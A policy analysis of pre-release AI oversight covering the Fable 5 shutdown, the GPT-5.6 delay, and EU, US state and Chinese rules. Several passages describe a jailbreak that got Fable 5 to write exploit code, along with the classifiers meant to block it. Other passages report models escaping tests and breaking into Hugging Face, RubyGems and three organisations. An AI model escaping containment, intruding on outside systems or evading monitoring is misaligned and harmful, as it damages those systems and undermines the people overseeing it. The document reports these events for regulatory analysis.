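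*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published. CBS News found it still unpublished on September 10, and there is no sign that the White House has released it since. Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark, but the order does not classify the framework. When Axios asked about this, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration could publish its definitions, its deadlines and the names of the deciding officials without revealing any tests. Until it does, companies outside the meetings can't plan for the review, and allied governments can't tell whether they might count as trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) also notes this gap.

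### Claude Fable 5, from launch to shutdown

The biggest dispute came before the framework existed. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for general use and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied.

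The US government had helped test those safeguards. Government teams, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking them before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. It apparently first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

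At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive to cut off every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

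### How serious was the jailbreak?

Fable 5's main defence against hacking requests is a set of classifiers. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something within that margin, while a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous task. Both are less serious than a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic considered the Amazon technique minor. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the technique gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get from other models, and Fable 5 would have passed an added-risk standard.

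The government may have been applying a different standard. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and that it and Fable 5 differ only in their safeguards. An official who learned three days after launch that one of those safeguards had failed could reasonably have worried about what else would get through. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would score low on added ability, but it might score quite high on ease of use, since Anthropic had described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.

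The two sides' public accounts leave large gaps:

| Question | What the government said | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| Why stop the models? | Hostile actors might jailbreak them | The letter gave no specific reason; officials described a narrow jailbreak |
| What was the evidence? | It published none | Officials gave it only verbally; the company later reviewed the Amazon report |
| Was a halt justified? | Yes, on national security grounds | No; the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models |
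| Why lift the controls? | Two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's words | It had worked with the government on a new safeguard and deeper cooperation |

Anthropic has published much more than the government, but it had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor. Its tests are specific enough for anyone who obtains the Amazon report to repeat, whereas the government's case is impossible to check.

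### The new safeguard and the end of the controls

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. However, Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying. The 99% figure applies only to this technique.

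CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Techopedia reports that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic didn't claim that in its announcement. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, its view is hard to reconcile with the directive. CAISI's own report would show what it concluded.

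On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. In a letter quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

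Anthropic also announced four undertakings:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its own technical staff will help the testers.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
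- It will work with the government and other companies on a common voluntary standard.

Anthropic presented these as its own commitments, and it isn't clear whether the government made any of them a condition for lifting the controls. They go beyond the executive order, which provides for access to models but doesn't mention safeguards. They don't set a minimum testing period.

### Export controls as a way to stop a release

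Export controls usually restrict what a company can send abroad, but American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. This is how the government could use its power over trade to shut down a product in California. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation and advised developers to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

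Export controls help a government act quickly because they take effect immediately and officials don't need to persuade a court first. But they suit this danger poorly, because the directive left Americans free to use the models, and an American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal can. The directive cut off everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A developer that had checked its customers' passports could have kept selling to Americans without fixing the jailbreak. Export controls would also do little about an open-weight model after release.

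The legal position is uncertain too. In the past, the Commerce Department generally did not consider software exported when someone used it on a company's own servers. A developer might therefore have a good argument against such a directive, but few ways to raise it in court. If the directive rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as seems likely, it would be exempt from most of the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies' decisions.

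### The delay to GPT-5.6

With OpenAI, the government intervened before the launch. On June 24, Sam Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to The Information. OpenAI publicly confirmed the request when it started the preview on June 26, and said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies got access.

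The remaining details come mostly from unnamed sources. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites one who said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick also spoke to Altman, and wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Techopedia's account is harsher, with Lutnick reportedly warning Altman not to release the model without approval.

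It is also unclear how much control the government had during the preview. OpenAI said publicly that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which sounds as if it was notifying officials. But Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", which, if accurate, means officials were deciding who could buy a commercial product.

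The limits ended on July 8. According to a source cited by Axios, the Commerce Department had approved a wider release after more testing. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* notes that US authorities did not confirm this publicly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of July 8 reports that a White House official denied that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", saying OpenAI didn't need one.

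OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and praised the government's technical abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). His comments are some evidence that the delay improved the product, but he had good reason to be polite, and they don't show how many of the changes were safety fixes.

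### Has the scheme become a licence?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". It argues that nobody outside the government knows what makes a model too dangerous to release, or what would make it safe enough. It also argues that developers have no formal way to appeal and must negotiate in private, and that companies that skip the supposedly voluntary tests can expect retaliation. Cato opposes drug-style approval for AI, but thinks this arrangement is in some ways worse, because a drug regulator must at least give technical reasons and follow a procedure set by Congress. Adam Thierer, who also objected to the licensing proposals of 2023, described the August framework as a "de facto licensing regime".

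Cato is right about the criteria. The threshold is secret, and the reported definitions are vague. The government has never publicly explained which fact about Fable 5 justified the directive or which change justified lifting it. Cato is also mostly right about appeals, because the order creates no rights and export law offers few.

The claim about licensing is harder to assess, because the government treated different releases very differently.

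| Release in 2026 | What the government is known to have done | Closest instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, June | Tested it before launch, then forced a shutdown three days after | Power to recall |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Forced a shutdown, then allowed selected American users | Recall, then conditional clearance |
| GPT-5.6, June and July | Asked for a limited preview and reportedly approved customers | Conditional clearance |
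| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, July | Received it before release | Access for testing |
| New models from Meta and SpaceXAI, July | No reported intervention | None known |

A true licensing system would have required permission for every release it covered. Google's release seems to have gone ahead without a dispute, though the main evidence is Google's own statement that it had shared the model. The Meta and SpaceXAI releases are weaker evidence, because those companies were still behind the leaders and their models may not have been good enough at hacking to worry anyone. So the smooth releases are consistent with a scheme that leaves most developers alone, but also with one that requires permission only for the most capable models, which is what most supporters of licensing have in mind.

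The government's security reasons explain the pattern fairly well. It intervened over the models it thought were exceptionally good at hacking, and these came from two rival companies. There were grounds to suspect retaliation in Anthropic's case, since the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But retaliation alone explains the pattern less well, because OpenAI's model faced limits too. The security reasons don't answer the complaint about procedure, because a government can have a good reason to stop a model and still owe the developer a written explanation.

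Cato's claim about companies that avoid testing doesn't fit the Fable 5 case. Anthropic had let the government test the safeguards before launch, and the government stopped the model anyway. That is a bad precedent for a voluntary scheme, because a developer might seek an early review mainly for some assurance that officials won't object later. Cato writes that Anthropic claimed to have received such assurances, but the company's statements of June 12 and June 30 mention only the testing.

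The best evidence for Cato's view, if Politico's account is correct, is that Anthropic resisted the administration's request to withdraw Fable 5 and a compulsory order followed. OpenAI received its own request less than two weeks later and agreed, though it said it didn't like the arrangement. OpenAI would have found it hard to treat that request as optional. No developer is publicly known to have refused one of these requests and kept its model on the market.

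Both disputes happened while the agencies were still building the scheme, so the finished version may work better. But Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5.1 in September followed much the same pattern as the return of Mythos 5 in June. The White House has since added an accord of voluntary commitments, but developers still have no published threshold, no right to written reasons and no one to appeal to.

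## What do laws already in force require before release?

The European Union, California and China have published rules on what a developer must do before a release. Of these, only China's require a company to wait for a regulator's consent. New York and Illinois have enacted laws much like California's, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. The White House also has a testing framework but has kept it private.

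### What a developer must do before a European launch

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, mostly those above the Act's compute threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to test the model, including by attacking it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to keep the model secure. The article sets no pass mark, and most of the detail is in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted.

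The Code is voluntary. A developer can sign it and use it to show compliance with the Act, or show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a signatory can still be in breach of the Act. The Act's duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply.

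The first deadline below comes from the Act and the others from the Code.

| When | What the developer owes |
|---|---|
| Within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it | Notice to the Commission |
| Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before launch | A finished safety framework, which goes to the AI Office within five business days |
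| Before launch | A full risk assessment, outside evaluation unless an exception applies, and a decision that the risks are acceptable |
| By launch | A model report, or an interim version followed by the full report up to 15 business days later |
| After launch | An updated report at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |

"Launch" here means placing the model on the EU market, whether or not the developer charges for it. Giving a European bank early access would therefore probably count, but a preview limited to American organisations, such as Anthropic's preview of Mythos 5.1, would not.

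A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, so the Commission may know about the model months before there is anything to test.

The risk assessment must cover four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The testers must get at least as much capability out of the model as the relevant attackers could, which is a demanding standard if those attackers include skilled criminals.

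Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model for these risks. The developer picks them, so they have the same conflict of interest as other private auditors. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means. The Code mentions access to the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and a helpful-only version, but only as appropriate, so a developer could argue that ordinary queries were enough. It is also unsettled how qualified and how independent the evaluators need to be. The European Commission has said that the AI Office is consulting experts on both questions.

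A developer can skip outside evaluation if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

A developer can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the developer must have no other reason to think it riskier. This saves much repeated work on minor updates. But a model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference even if no outsider assessed it. The Code is also unclear about whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small updates could add up to a large change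 without any outside evaluation.

### The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable

For each of the four named dangers, the developer defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It states in its framework which safeguards each level requires, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must withhold, restrict or recall the model, fix the problem, and repeat the assessment. The same rule applies to continued development and internal use of the model.

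The Code provides for refusing a release, but it leaves the refusal to the developer. The imagined model whose safeguards keep out 90% of criminal groups fails if the developer's framework requires 95% and passes if it requires 85%. The developer must justify its threshold to the AI Office, which can question it, but nobody has set a common figure.

The Code lists staged access for vetted users, an option between full release and no release, as one possible safeguard. Kuśmierz (2026), in *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, sees Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model as an example and thinks other developers may soon have to do the same.

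The model report is the strongest part of the Code. It must contain:

- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would stop holding
- every test result relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- available reports from the outside evaluators
- an account of how the developer decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders influenced the decision

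This is far more than the one-sentence assurance OpenAI once gave METR. The AI Office can also ask for more samples. The account of outside influence also covers governments. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI should say there whether the US government's request for a limited preview affected its decision, unless US national security law requires it to leave that out.

A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to launch a model. The European Commission said in July 2026 that advanced models must be evaluated before they go on the EU market, but the developer has to arrange that evaluation. The AI Office may receive the model report as late as launch day. If it accepts an interim version because it considers the developer to be acting in good faith, a model launched on Monday, June 1 might not have a full report until June 22. The interim version must explain why the risks are acceptable, but the developer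 can submit the test results later. If a reviewer then found a serious mistake in those results, people would already have been using the model for three weeks.

### What the Commission has been able to do since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information. If those aren't enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model through an API or to the source code.

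The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order a risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine developers for refusing access or supplying false information.

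Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice. Anthropic received neither a written explanation nor a hearing before it had to shut down Fable 5. The European procedure is fairer to developers but much slower, and regulators may not have weeks to exchange letters when a released model has a dangerous flaw.

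The Commission has the power to restrict a model, but nobody has tested whether it could use that power to block a first launch. Restricting a model after release may achieve less than it seems to. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can say it has solved the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses a different one.

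The AI Office has few people for this work. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but should get more political backing, money and technical expertise. The Commission's July plan includes helping to build up third-party evaluation in Europe, which would let the office rely less on its own staff.

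### The planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission's first major cases will probably be about models that escaped during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations. The AI Office asked both companies for information in October. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered these insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

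Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

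The main legal problem is that Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the Act to Soares as "product legislation" built around concepts such as "placing on the market". On this view, a model its developer has never offered to anyone isn't yet a product. That would help OpenAI, whose technical report said that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in.

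The Commission has several possible replies. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Article 55 covers systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it, and the Act's preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that models used only inside a company may fall under the Act. The research exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally means a planned trial outside the laboratory, and both companies had meant to keep their tests contained.

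The Commission may have a stronger argument under its July 2025 guidance, which says that later changes by the original developer don't create a new model. If an escaped test version came from the same training run as a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could say that the model was on the market all along. OpenAI and Anthropic would find that harder to rebut than a claim about an unreleased research model. The outcome may therefore depend on which models were involved and how the companies trained them, as well as on what "research" means.

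The Commission already seems to assume that the Act covers some accidents in testing. Soares reports that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Under the Code, a signatory should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. But the Code is only a way to show compliance with the Act, so breaking it during a test carries no fine if the Act doesn't apply to that test.

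The companies could also point to the timing. Both had discovered the break-ins by the end of July, before the Commission's power to fine began on August 2. But the duties had already been in force for a year, so it is unclear how much this argument would help them.

If the companies win, the Act will do little about a dangerous model until its developer is ready to launch it, although laws on computer crime and liability would still apply. The Commission could require precautions for internal tests if it wins. One precaution, which Pandit suggested to Soares, is restricting a model's internet access until the developer has solved the safety problem.

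### Three American states rely on disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also requires a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, which the developer must publish before or when it deploys the model.

All frontier developers must describe the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large ones must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to involve any.

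Under SB 53, deploying a model includes giving it to a third party to use, so a developer that gives partners access on day 30 and the public access on day 60 must publish its report by day 30. Giving someone access mainly to evaluate the model doesn't count as deployment, so a reviewer can see it before the developer publishes the report.

New York's RAISE Act was much stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred releases that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought the text close to California's. An audit requirement was also dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry,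 according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is the first American law to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Otherwise, it closely mirrors the California and New York laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

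| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
| Public documents | Safety framework; transparency report by release | Much the same | Much the same |
| Reports to the state | Summaries of risks from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours; a statement of who owns the developer | Safety incidents |
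| Who checks | The attorney general; the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general | An independent auditor, once a year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Separate limits for first and later violations |

California's rules on internal use go further than most release rules. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have largely copied this approach. But the developer writes the summary, and California's office can't require the developer to let it test the model.

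SB 53 would also miss many accidents. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins at the three organisations hurt nobody and happened during a test, so Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report them to California. *Trust but Verify* argues that the state needs to make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

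### How much can disclosure and audits achieve?

The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 with the American securities laws, under which a company must tell investors the truth but the government doesn't say whether its shares are a good buy. SB 315 likewise gives Illinois no power to declare a model good or bad. The comparison is useful, but an investor who reads a worrying report can refuse to buy the shares, while a hospital that criminals attack with an AI model may never have been the developer's customer. Disclosure helps the hospital only if someone else, such as a journalist, a large customer or a legislator, reads the report and pressures the developer.

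The state laws do make some promises enforceable. A large developer that publishes a framework in California and then ignores it can face a penalty. Previously, it could drop a voluntary promise without breaking any law. But this also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a promise to "test as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to "test for biological risks for four weeks." *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices that California still has to make.

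The Illinois audits have the same weakness, because auditors will check a developer against its own standards. Suppose one developer promises to release a model only if its safeguards stop 95% of attacks, and another promises 70%. If their safeguards actually stop 93% and 75%, the first developer fails its audit and the second passes, despite much weaker protection. Audits are still useful because they can reveal that a developer didn't run tests it claimed to have run. They would be more useful with a minimum standard that applied to every developer.

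State penalties are small for the companies most likely to pay them. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that most of the duties in Illinois fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. California and New York use the same figure. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum of $1 million is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 3%. A $1 million fine won't deter a developer that expects a large profit from an early release, though a state could count several violations, and bad publicity may cost more than the fine.

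Even so, the three laws require similar documents, so a company can prepare one set and adapt it for each. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. How long the state laws last depends partly on whether Congress overrides them.

### China's assessment and filing system

China has required a form of pre-release review since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. The requirement applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "capacity for social mobilization" (Carvao gives these translations), which includes nearly any public chatbot. Before opening such a service, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

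The company that offers the service must file, whether or not it built the model. To apply, it sends the regulator's provincial office its assessment report, the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can test the model themselves by entering questions, and the national office makes the final decision. A company that only connects its product to an already filed model usually goes through a simpler local registration.

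The tests are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised uses such as medicine. The first group includes incitement to overthrow the state, damage to national unity, terrorism, violence and obscenity. The company can do the assessment itself or pay someone else to do it.

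| What the assessors check | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
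| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

These requirements are much more exact than anything in the EU's Code. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would have only about a 3% chance of scoring 90% or more on 1,000 random questions. But the company writes the question bank and can train the model to do well on it, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would answer questions that nobody thought to include. A model can also pass while giving unacceptable answers to as many as 100 of the 1,000 questions.

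The limit on refusals in the last row of the table has no equivalent in the European or American laws. It prevents a developer from passing most safety tests with a model that refuses almost everything. In China the limit also has a political purpose. The questions that a model must answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so the model has to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept.

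The standard is officially only a recommendation, but a company that ignores it is unlikely to get its filing accepted. American guidance can similarly become binding when a purchaser insists on it.

### Political content and dangerous abilities

The Chinese assessment mostly examines the content a model produces, while the EU's Code mostly addresses a model's capabilities. In China, a chatbot would be marked wrong for accurately describing the killing of protesters near Tiananmen Square in 1989. A model that could break into a well-defended computer network might still pass, because the standard doesn't test hacking ability under any of its 31 risks. The standard also has no separate test for helping with biological weapons or escaping human control.

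Chinese officials know about these dangers. The February 2024 technical document that preceded the national standard told companies to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make malware and biological weapons, but it set no sample size or pass rate for these risks. The two approaches partly overlap. Both cover discrimination, for example, and Western developers train their models to refuse many requests for violent or illegal material.

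The Interim Measures also don't apply to a company that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore use a model internally, or sell it only abroad, without filing. The measures regulate services, so they probably don't cover simply publishing a model's weights for download.

The regulator had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024, and the total passed 600 during 2025, so the system doesn't stop companies from launching many products. The regulator doesn't publish how many applications it rejects, and the reasons can be unclear even to the applicant. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of one Chinese AI company who said that its model had failed the first time for reasons the company didn't fully understand. The company asked competitors for advice, adjusted the model by guesswork and passed the second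 time. The whole process took months.

Carvao thinks the Chinese system and the American testing agreements share a motive, which is to let officials see powerful models early in case enforcement after release comes too late. He warns that an American safety review could gradually become a licensing regime unless it is limited to clearly defined dangers. China's experience supports the warning in one respect, because the procedure its law calls "filing" works as a licence. The regulator can refuse a filing, and the company can't lawfully open the service until its filing is accepted.

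### What is due before release, and who can refuse

| Law | Due before or at release | Can the authority refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, following the Code of Practice | Notice to the Commission, safety framework, full risk assessment, outside evaluation in most cases, and a model report, which may at first be an interim version | No approval is needed. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but whether it could block a first launch is untested |
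| California SB 53 | Published safety framework and transparency report | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework and transparency report, and a statement of ownership | No |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Published transparency report, and a safety framework from 2028 | No |
| China's Interim Measures | Security assessment and a filing that the regulator has accepted | Yes, by not accepting the filing. It can also order a company to suspend a service that is already open |

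## Could the US government be given the power to stop a release?

Congress could probably give the government the power to stop a release, but it hadn't done so by early December 2026. The Commerce Department had to rely on export controls to shut down Claude Fable 5 in June, a use of those laws that Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. Proposals for a power designed for this purpose differ mostly on who should hold it and when a judge should become involved.

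### Senator Warner's bills and early access

Senator Mark Warner's bills are the most specific about when the government would see a model. His Secure A.I. Development Act, introduced in July, would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before offering the model in interstate commerce, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. Over a year, the minimum fine would total $36.5 million, or about 0.07% of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, so it wouldn't deter the largest companies on its own.

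The bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Because the definition depends on what a model can do, it would include dangerous models trained with little computing power, but only testing would show whether the law applied.

Warner's later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would have given the government access 45 days before release. If UK AISI's light and standard tests took four weeks, 45 days would leave 17 for deeper tests and fixes, while 21 days would be too short even for the light and standard tests. Warner's attempt to advance the bill failed on September 29. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected to the powers it would give a new board and the Commerce Department.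 Cruz was then negotiating a different bill that would also let the government block models, so he probably objected less to the government having that power than to who would hold it and how much they would have.

### Who would make the decision?

The other main proposals say less about early access and more about who decides.

| Proposal | When the government gets access | Who sets the standard | Who may stop a release | What a court decides |
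|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, House bill, July | No fixed date; Commerce can order an extra assessment at any time | Congress sets a benefit-against-risk test, and Commerce writes the detailed rules | The Commerce Secretary | Nothing before the order takes effect |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks, September | Unsettled | Congress, through a duty of care | The government, to an extent still under discussion | The developer's challenge to a block |
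| Cantwell framework, October | Continuous testing | NIST | An independent auditor, by not confirming that the model meets the standards | Left for a bill to settle |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Through evaluators, who report imminent risks within 72 hours | No federal agency | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Whether to block the model at all |

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan developed from their June draft, contains the most detailed power to stop a release. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. An order would bind the developer as soon as it was served. It could cover development and internal use as well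 as release, and would normally apply to fine-tuned versions too.

The Secretary would have to describe the danger, any fix that would remove it, and the conditions for lifting the order. A final order would also need a written account of the facts and reasons. This is much more explanation than Anthropic received in June. The Secretary could also impose a milder restriction than a full shutdown, such as barring certain users or requiring a particular safeguard.

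The bill has a serious gap, though. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer. Commerce could raise that threshold by regulation but couldn't lower it, so only Congress could extend the emergency power to models below it.

The bill also doesn't require a review before each release. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. A developer whose verifier reported in January and July could release a new model in March without waiting for another report. The verifier would have seven days to file a supplement after deciding that its earlier findings no longer held, and 72 hours to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk.

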